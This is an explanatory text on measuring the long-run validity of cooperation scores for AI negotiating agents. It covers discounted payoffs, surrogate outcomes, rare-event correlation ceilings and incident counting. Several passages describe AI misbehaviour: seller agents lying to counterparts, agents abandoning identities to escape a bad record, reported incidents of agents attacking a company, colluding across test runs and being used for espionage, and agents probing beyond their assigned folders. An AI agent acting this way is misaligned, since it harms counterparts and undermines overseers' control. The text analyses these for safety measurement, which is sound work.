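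Some tests may lose validity faster than others. In more than 20 law schools, admission test scores became worse predictors of grades over the three years of study, but undergraduate grades did not. Both were used to predict the same law school grades, so a change in those grades alone can't explain the difference. Similarly, two cooperation games that predict first deals equally well could differ in how well they predict results a year later.

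Hulin and colleagues' main explanations are that practice changes people's abilities or the abilities a task requires. A model doesn't learn from practice if its weights stay fixed and it keeps no record of earlier interactions. But its counterparts can learn how it behaves, so its results may still get better or worse. *Test Validity from a Temporal Perspective* argues that researchers who assume stability should say how long they expect it to last and give evidence. A developer should therefore publish a cooperation score with the period over which it predicts results.

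### The two deals repeated

Suppose the seller's agent gets Deal A, the fast delivery at 115, by falsely claiming that nobody else can deliver in time. The buyer later discovers the lie and never returns, so the seller gains 45 once. An honest agent that reaches Deal B, the standard delivery at 80, gains 20 for the seller in every round.

To compare the two, we need a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of gaining 1 in the next round. It depends on how likely another round is and on how much the seller prefers money now. If another round is 80% likely and the seller values next round's money at 95% of today's, δ is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. The honest agent's gains are worth

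20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20 / (1 − δ)

Fair dealing is better for the seller if this exceeds 45, which happens when δ is above 25/45, or about 0.56. If the seller has no preference for earlier money, this means the relationship has to last more than 2.25 deals on average.

The table shows the results when δ is 0.8.

| | Exploitative agent | Fair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's gain from the first deal | 45 | 20 |
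| Seller's gain from the relationship | 45 | 100 |
| Joint surplus from the first deal | 50 | 40 |
| Joint surplus from the relationship | 50 | 200 |

The exploitative agent ranks higher on the first deal, whether the criterion is the seller's gain or the joint surplus. Both rankings reverse when the criterion covers the whole relationship. If every agent in a study behaves in one of these two ways, a score that correlates .40 with the seller's expected gain from the relationship will correlate −.40 with the seller's gain from the first deal. A researcher who stopped after one deal would conclude that higher scores predict worse results.

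Even in a longer study, exploitation can look better than fair dealing. Joint surplus is higher with the fair agent if δ is above 0.2, since 40/(1 − δ) then exceeds 50. But when δ is between 0.2 and 0.56, the seller still gains more from exploitation, although it lowers the joint surplus. A long-run criterion based only on the principal's gain would therefore reward exploitation in short relationships.

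It would also reward well-hidden exploitation. Suppose the buyer has a probability q of discovering the lie after each deal and otherwise returns to be exploited again. The exploitative agent's gains are then worth 45/(1 − δ(1 − q)), and fair dealing is better for the seller only if

q > 1.25 × (1 − δ) / δ

With δ at 0.8, buyers would have to discover the lie more than 31% of the time. If they discovered it only 5% of the time, as Agent Y's counterparts did in the earlier example about disputes, δ would have to be above 0.96.

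### Whether people stay away

The calculation assumes that buyers who feel badly treated will buy elsewhere. Anderson and Simester (2010), in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, tested a milder version of this in a randomised experiment with more than 50,000 customers of a retailer. Customers who bought a product and later saw the same retailer selling it for less placed fewer orders over 28 months. The effect was largest among the retailer's most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. A study that counted only the original sales would have missed these lost orders. The retailer hadn't deceived anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how many orders a retailer would lose if customers discovered a lie.

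Feelings about one negotiation can also predict the results of the next. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The Objective Value of Subjective Value*, had people negotiate in two rounds and measured their feelings after the first, using the approach behind the Subjective Value Inventory. People who felt better about the first round achieved more in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for the first round's economic results. Their feelings also predicted whether they wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while the economic results did not.

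This is a good reason to collect counterparts' ratings early. But the researchers measured these feelings rather than randomly assigning them, so some other trait, such as being easy to work with, may explain both the feelings and the later success.

### Whether AI agents respond to a record

If buyers use AI agents, the long-run cost of exploitation depends on whether those agents respond to past behaviour. *CoopEval* tested four arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents:

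- Repetition: the same players meet again and can respond to each other's earlier moves.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but see their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players can let a third party move for them, under a published rule that depends on who else has delegated.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

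In theory, all four can sustain cooperation if future rounds are likely enough. To see whether language models would cooperate in practice, the researchers had six models play four games. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

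| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

The margins of error are too wide to be sure whether repetition or mediation ranks higher. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, also cautions that the study compares particular versions of each arrangement. The models voted on which contract or mediator to use, but they had no way to agree on what counted as a good reputation. Tewolde suggests that contracts may work better because they make the incentives explicit, while a reputation requires an agent to interpret a history.

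The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. An agent dealing with such models would be penalized for a bad record but gain little from a good one, so reputation would be a poor measure of what good conduct is worth to the agent's principal.

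The models' cooperation also didn't depend on the chance of future rounds in the way the calculation implies. Under repetition, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to cooperation. That alone isn't irrational, because cooperation in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma is worthwhile whenever this chance is above 50%, and all the tested values were higher. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round, while a player who defects gets 3 once and then 1 per round if the other player retaliates. Under reputation, however, cooperation increased when future rounds became less likely, which the theory doesn't explain.

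These results also show how a one-shot test could mislead. Without any arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected, so a score from single games would hardly distinguish them. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, but it had the lowest average payoff of the six models when games were repeated. One model is weak evidence, but a company that chose GPT-4o for its one-shot score might have been disappointed by its long-run results.

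A study of long-run outcomes therefore needs to record which arrangement was in force. An agent may keep its word only because a contract penalises it for breaking it. If some agents work under contracts and others don't, their breach rates will partly reflect the contracts. Agents can also become hard to compare when an arrangement works well. *CoopEval* simulated users moving to whichever models earned more, and the average payoff under repetition rose to 0.99. At that level, there is almost no variation in the outcome for a cooperation score to predict.

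### What to log, and what can distort it

Companies can record several outcomes of a relationship without asking anyone's opinion.

| Outcome | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed dealings | Share of counterparts with a further need who return within a set period | Some can't easily leave |
| Renegotiation | Changes after the agreement, who asked for them and who gained | The same entry can cover an honest problem and a threat |
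| Breach | Share of obligations due that the agent didn't meet | Counterparts may not detect it |
| Reputation | How often new counterparts who know the agent's record accept or refuse it | The agent may have changed its identity |

Researchers need to know the details of a renegotiation. A simple count would treat a seller that asks to ship on Thursday because its carrier cancelled the same as one that refuses to ship unless the buyer pays another 20. Dispute rates add little unless researchers also know how much exploitation counterparts fail to notice.

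Counterparts can renew a deal because they are locked in, even if the relationship is bad. Suppose the buyer in Deal A knows that it could gain 20 per round from another seller instead of 5. With δ at 0.8, switching would be worth 15/(1 − 0.8), or 75. If the buyer would have to spend 80 on new software to switch, it will stay. The exploitative agent then has a perfect renewal rate, just like a fair agent whose customers are happy. A buyer with no other supplier will also stay, because gaining 5 is better than gaining nothing. Researchers should therefore record what alternatives each counterpart had and compare agents mainly on counterparts who could have left at little cost.

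Reputation has the opposite weakness, because the seller may be able to leave. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an agent can build up a good reputation, exploit it for one large gain and return under a new identity. The same owner may also run several agents at once. In the example, exploitation yields 25 more per deal than fair dealing. If a new identity costs less than 25 and new buyers are always available, the seller does better by exploiting a new buyer every round, whatever the value of δ. A marketplace that logged reputation by account name would record many short-lived accounts, with no sign that they belonged to one seller. It should therefore attach reputation to whoever controls the agent, if it can identify them.

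Observing only the relationships that survived also biases results. Suppose an agent has 100 buyers, exploits 50 of them and treats the other 50 fairly. The exploited buyers leave, and a year later the remaining buyers all gain 20 per deal, the same as the customers of an agent that never exploited anyone. A researcher who surveyed only current customers would find no difference between the agents. Had the researcher included every buyer from their first deal, they would have found an average gain of 12.5 with the first agent and 20 with the second.

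The remedy is to list every relationship when it begins and to follow the ones that end. The Navy psychologists took a similar precaution when they allowed pilots to nominate men "living or dead". Relationships still running when the study closes also need care, because one that began a month earlier has had little time to fail. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, accounts for this.

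### When the model is gone before the results arrive

The practical objection to long-run criteria is that developers replace models too quickly. Anthropic ran Project Deal with Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and Erdogan and colleagues were already testing Opus 5.5 in 2026. By the end of a study as long as Anderson and Simester's, few people would probably still use the model it tested. If a company replaced the model behind its agent halfway through, researchers also couldn't attribute a renewed contract to either version.

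Simulations can help, because two agents can complete a hundred rounds far faster than two companies could. But simulations can't show how a real customer will react a year later. Another option is to use an early outcome as a substitute for the late one, as medical researchers do when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when such a substitution is valid. A test of whether a treatment affects the substitute must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. The early outcome has to help predict the late one, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect. With the choice of agent in place of the treatment, this second requirement is

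P(late outcome | early outcome, agent) = P(late outcome | early outcome)

In other words, once we know the early outcome, knowing which agent handled the deal doesn't help us predict the late one. A correlation between early and late outcomes isn't enough to establish this. Suppose researchers randomly assign buyers to three agents, ask the buyers after a week whether they are satisfied, and check whether they return within a year.

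| Agent | Satisfied after a week | Satisfied buyers who return | Dissatisfied buyers who return | All buyers who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 70% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Careless | 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 50% | 30% | 48% |

For the fair and careless agents, satisfaction meets the condition. Satisfied buyers return at the same rate whichever of the two agents they had, so the early ranking matches the late one. The persuasive agent does not meet the condition because it pleases buyers with claims that many of them later discover are false. Researchers who had studied only the first two agents would expect 75% of the persuasive agent's buyers to return. That agent has the best early result and the worst late one, even though satisfied buyers are more likely to return than dissatisfied ones with all three agents.

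This failure has also occurred in medicine. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports a trial of two such drugs in patients for whom the drugs had been shown to suppress the irregular beats. Of 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

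Measurement error can also make the condition fail. If satisfaction is what determines whether buyers return, but a survey measures it poorly, the agent's identity will still help to predict who returns. More raters or better questions could fix this, but they wouldn't help in the case of the persuasive agent, where the early outcome doesn't reflect the lie.

Several early outcomes together are more likely to capture the whole effect than one alone. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combined early outcomes in *The Surrogate Index* to study a job-training programme in California. They found that employment during the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

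For AI agents, the early outcomes should include whatever a counterpart is likely to discover later. Auditing the seller's claims, or showing the hidden facts to a fresh copy of the buyer's agent, could expose the persuasive agent within days. Researchers could use older models to test whether these early outcomes meet Prentice's condition, then measure the same outcomes in new models. They should still follow some of the new models' relationships to the end, because a new model may have ways of pleasing buyers that the older ones lacked.

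## Rare severe conflicts and the limit they set on measured validity

Following relationships to the end works for common outcomes, such as a buyer's return, but works badly for the rare ones that people fear most. An agent might wipe a counterpart's records during a dispute, or join other agents in attacking a company, perhaps once in 100,000 dealings or less. A cooperation score that identified such agents in advance would be more useful than one that predicted prices. But it would also be harder to validate, because the rarer an event is, the lower the validity coefficient that even an excellent score can reach, and the more dealings researchers need to estimate it.

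### The ceiling on the correlation

Suppose a researcher records each dealing as 1 if a severe conflict occurred and 0 if not. The base rate, p, is the share of dealings recorded as 1. Reverse the cooperation score so that a higher number means more risk, and standardise it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its correlation with severe conflict is then

r = p × (mean score in dealings with a severe conflict) / √(p(1 − p))

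The numerator is the covariance, and √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1. The correlation is highest when every dealing with a conflict has a higher score than every dealing without one, so that the conflicts make up exactly the top fraction p. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the mean of that top fraction is φ(z)/p, where z is the score that cuts it off and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. Substituting this gives

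highest possible r = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

| Base rate | Cut-off z | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | .80 |
| 10% | 1.28 | .58 |
| 1% | 2.33 | .27 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | .11 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | .04 |

A score that ranks every dealing perfectly would have a validity coefficient of only .11 for an event that occurs once in 1,000 dealings. Barbiero (2024) explains in *Maximal point-polyserial correlation for non-normal random distributions* that two variables can correlate perfectly only if their distributions have the same shape, and a yes-or-no outcome can't have the shape of a continuous score. At a base rate of 1%, the outcome is 0 for 99% of dealings although their scores vary widely, so no straight line fits well.

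The ceiling also depends on how the scores are distributed. At a base rate of 1%, it is .17 if the scores are spread evenly and .46 if they follow an exponential distribution, in which a few scores lie far above the rest. Gradstein (1986), in *Maximal Correlation Between Normal and Dichotomous Variables*, recommends judging an observed correlation against this ceiling instead of against 1. With normally distributed scores and a base rate of 1%, a correlation of .10 is more than a third of the maximum, although it looks negligible when compared with 1.

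The effect is large in real data. Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, used records of 60,415 Canadian offenders to correlate 109 yes-or-no items on a risk form with officers' overall ratings of risk. When an item applied to fewer than 10% or more than 90% of offenders, the correlation was generally no higher than about .20. The distance of an item's base rate from 50% accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the correlations. Some of this variation could reflect real differences in how strongly the items were related to the ratings, since the items recorded different things and officers may have been unsure how to interpret unusual ones.

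The practical limit is even lower for AI agents, because an agent has the same score in all its dealings and even a dangerous agent behaves well in most of them. Suppose half of a company's agents get into a severe conflict in 0.02% of their dealings and the other half in 0.18%, and a score separates the two groups perfectly. The second group's risk is nine times the first's, yet the score correlates only .03 with whether a single dealing leads to severe conflict.

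Counting each agent's conflicts over many dealings avoids this limit. If the dealings are independent, the same score correlates about .25 with the number of conflicts in 100 dealings and .93 with the number in 10,000. But for a one-in-a-million event, each agent would need about 10 million dealings.

### Too few events

The ceiling would remain even with unlimited data. With a million dealings and a base rate of 0.1%, a researcher would observe about 1,000 severe conflicts and could estimate the coefficient precisely, but the coefficient for a normally distributed score couldn't exceed .11. Sampling error is a separate problem. With only 1,000 dealings, there is a 37% chance of observing no severe conflicts, in which case the coefficient can't be computed.

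Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, describe a similar pair of problems in predicting suicide. Suppose the risk is 1% among people without some risk factor and 2% among people with it. A study with a 90% chance of detecting the difference needs more than 5,000 people if half of them have the factor, and more than 14,000 if only a tenth do. A larger sample solves this first problem, but it doesn't make a prediction about any one person much more likely to be right.

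Results can also look settled long before they are. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated studies of an event with a base rate of 2%. Four ways of estimating the risks gave similar models after about ten events. But 8,000 cases, or about 160 events, were not enough to certify the decisions based on those risks in any of 1,000 simulations. 64,000 cases, or about 1,283 events, were enough in more than 99% of them.

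Using the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of a correlation can avoid the ceiling. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dealing with a severe conflict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen dealing without one. It is .5 for a score that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because it compares one dealing of each kind, it doesn't depend directly on how common severe conflicts are. In Babchishin and Helmus's data, an item about earlier offences against disabled or infirm victims applied to only 0.6% of offenders. Its correlation with the risk rating was .06, but its AUC was .72, which they count as a large effect.

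A reliable AUC estimate still requires enough events. With ten severe conflicts and any number of peaceful dealings, a score with no predictive value would have an AUC above .65 about one time in twenty. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) used simulations based on health records in which 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt. In these simulations, the AUC's reliability depended on the number of events, not the base rate, and its bias was close to zero with 1,000 events. Observing 1,000 severe conflicts at a base rate of 0.1% would take about a million dealings.

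### Why most warnings are false

A score with a high AUC can still give warnings about particular dealings that are unlikely to be right. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test should lead to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. This standard is hard to meet for rare events. If severe conflict occurs in 0.1% of dealings, someone who always predicts no severe conflict is right 99.9% of the time.

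Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it gives a warning before 90% of severe conflicts. Its specificity is also 90%, so it gives no warning in 90% of the dealings that stay peaceful. In a million dealings, the expected results are:

| | Severe conflict | No severe conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
| No warning | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |

Only 900 of the 100,800 warnings are correct, or about 0.9%. The test is right in 90% of all dealings, which is worse than always predicting peace. People easily confuse the 90% with the 0.9%. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen noticed their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy.

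Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how good a test would have to be. This ratio is how many times more likely a warning is before an event than otherwise, which here is 90%/10%, or 9. Multiplying the odds of a conflict by the ratio gives the odds after a warning, so odds of 1 to 999 become 9 to 999. For half of all warnings to be correct, the ratio would have to be 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at a base rate of 0.1%. Pollanen estimates that the tools US courts use to assess defendants have ratios of about 2 to 6. Rescaling a score to give more realistic probabilities doesn't help, because it leaves the dealings in the same order.

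Shortening the period that a prediction covers makes the problem worse. *Suicide risk assessment* models predictions about patients who have recently left psychiatric care. For each correct prediction there are about 77 false positives over a year, but at least 4,600 over a single day. A company would similarly be better at predicting which agents will cause a severe conflict during a year than which deal will end in one.

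### What a clean record can show

Most agents will finish a test without a single severe conflict. If such conflicts are independent and have probability p in each dealing, the chance of observing none in n dealings is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a researcher who observes 3,000 dealings without a severe conflict can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. An agent with a rate just under that could still cause almost 1,000 severe conflicts in a million dealings. If a company allowed at most one severe conflict in 100,000 dealings, each agent would need about 300,000 dealings without one to show that it met the limit. The rule also assumes that the test dealings resemble the real ones, which is doubtful if agents can recognise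 a test.

Researchers can learn more from tests without failures if they measure how close each one came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that refuses a request nearly every time may still have a small probability of complying, which researchers can estimate from its output probabilities or by repeating the request many times. Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities across a set of requests rose predictably with the number of requests. To forecast it for a larger set, they transformed the ten highest probabilities from a small test, fitted a line to them and extended the line.

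Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a danger is remote or likely, but they are too rough to rank similar agents. They depend heavily on which ten requests happen to show the highest risk, and they assume that later requests are of the same kind. The study also looked at single requests, whereas a severe conflict may develop over many messages between agents.

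### What incidents can show

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reviews three incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In the two that became public in August 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and agents running on an Anthropic model coordinated across supposedly separate test runs. In the third, which became public in November 2025, a hacking group used teams of Claude agents for espionage.

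In all three incidents, the agents did harm by working together. As with colluding sellers, agents with high cooperation scores might be more likely to cause such incidents, so researchers should count them separately from destructive conflicts.

The number of agents in an incident can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some of OpenAI's agents gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue the attack. Anderson warns that failures may be highly correlated, either because agents influence each other or because something in a shared environment affects them all. If n agents take part and ρ is the correlation between their conduct, they provide about as much information as

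n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For 1,000 agents and a correlation of .9, this comes to 1.1, so the incident is close to a single event. Even with a correlation of .1, it comes to only about 10. Anderson notes that nobody yet knows how strongly the agents influenced each other, since those that found the others' messages may already have been misbehaving.

Three incidents also don't give a rate, because nobody has counted the dealings in which something similar could have happened. Suppose model X caused three incidents and model Y caused one. If companies used X for 30 million dealings and Y for 2 million, X has the lower rate, one in 10 million against one in 2 million. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, make the same point about incident reports in general, and recommend following a defined group of agents from the start, as medical researchers do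 with people. Even a complete count from tests like OpenAI's wouldn't give the rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring for its evaluation.

### Near misses and milder precursors

If disasters are too rare to count, researchers can instead count more common events that might lead to them, such as near misses and milder precursors. A near miss is a dealing that would have ended in disaster but for luck or a safeguard, as when an agent tries to delete a counterpart's records but is blocked because it lacks permission. A milder precursor is conduct, such as a threat, that tends to come before worse conduct. If near misses occur in 1% of dealings and disasters in 0.01%, counting near misses instead of disasters raises the ceiling on measured validity for a normally distributed score from .04 to .27 and gives a study a hundred times as many events.

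Jiang and Colditz tested whether curiosity is a precursor to probing in 200 agents built on nine models. Each agent did the same 18 tasks. They recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened a file in its task folder that it didn't need, and "probing" when it went beyond its assignment, for example by searching outside the folder or trying something that was blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23% of tasks and probing in 18%. An agent that had already been curious during a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe, after adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. The 95% interval runs from 1.08 to 3.55, so the link could be strong or very weak.

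Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the remaining twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. A company that monitored only curiosity would have concluded that its agents were becoming safer. Probing is much less serious than a disaster, and the study can't show whether agents that probe more are more likely to cause one.

Near misses and disasters may also have different causes. Suppose that in a million dealings, a clumsy agent has 99 near misses and one disaster, while a more capable agent has five of each. Choosing the agent with fewer near misses would mean five times as many disasters. The same problem arose with the persuasive agent whose satisfied buyers didn't return, because there too the early outcome meant different things for different agents.

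Fanshawe and Fazel raise a similar doubt about predicting suicidal thoughts instead of suicide, since most people who have such thoughts don't die by suicide. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts still matter in themselves, and so do an agent's threats and attempts at sabotage. Researchers can therefore use such near misses as a criterion in their own right, but they should not present the resulting validity coefficient as if it applied to disasters.

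### Staged tests

Researchers can also stage the dangerous situation, as Anthropic did when it gave three agents incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program. If half of the agents in a staged conflict commit sabotage, the base rate is 50% and the ceiling on measured validity is .80. A few hundred runs may then be enough to compare agents, without harming anyone outside the simulation.

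A staged test measures what an agent does once a conflict has begun. The rate of disasters in ordinary use also depends on how often the agent gets into conflicts:

rate of disasters = rate of dangerous situations × share of them that end in disaster

Suppose 20% of agent A's staged conflicts end in disaster, but only 5% of agent B's do. If A gets into such a conflict once in 100,000 dealings in real work and B once in 10,000, A causes 2 disasters per million dealings and B causes 5. An agent that communicates clearly might prevent conflicts that another would have to resolve, and the staged test would not measure this. Researchers should therefore combine staged tests with records of how often comparable conflicts arise in real work.

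### Judging a score by expected cost

Another response is to weight each event by the loss it causes. This stops a hundred trivial disputes from counting for more than one disaster, but it increases sampling error. Suppose 10,000 dealings include 100 disputes that each cost $100 and one disaster that costs $1 million. Almost all the variance in losses comes from the disaster, so the validity coefficient depends mainly on the score of the one agent that caused it. Using the logarithm of each loss would make the coefficient more stable, but the disaster would then count only three times as much as a $100 dispute. Severity-weighted loss therefore describes well what a company wants to avoid, but it can validate a score only if the data include many severe events.

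A company usually needs to make a decision more than it needs a coefficient, and it can judge a score by how much the decisions based on it cost. Suppose the company uses the earlier test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and a severe conflict costs $1 million. Suppose also that a person can check a dealing for $2,000 before it goes ahead, and that checking prevents half of the severe conflicts that would otherwise occur.

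| Policy | Cost of checks per dealing | Expected loss per dealing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Check every dealing | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Check only after a warning | $202 | $550 | $752 |

Acting on the warnings reduces the total loss by about a quarter, although more than 99% of them are false and their correlation with severe conflict is only .08. Meehl and Rosen's comparison with the base rate would favour ignoring the warnings if it treated every mistake as equally bad, but here missing a conflict is far worse than making an unnecessary check. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) includes this judgement in its measures as a number for how willing an institution is to accept false alarms to avoid misses.

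Calculating expected cost still requires data. If a study observed only ten severe conflicts and the test gave a warning before nine of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even with 55% sensitivity, the policy would be worthwhile, at $926 per dealing. The base rate matters more in this example. If severe conflicts occurred in 0.01% of dealings instead of 0.1%, checking after each warning would cost $255 per dealing in total, compared with $100 for checking nothing. The company would need to know which rate was closer to the truth, and it couldn't learn that from a list of incidents.

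It may also be best to treat every agent alike. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the predictions of high suicide risk were false and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They conclude that mental health services should try to give all patients an adequate standard of care instead of choosing whom to help by predicted risk. Similarly, at a base rate of 0.1%, the company would do best to check every dealing, whatever the agent's score, if a check cost less than about $55.
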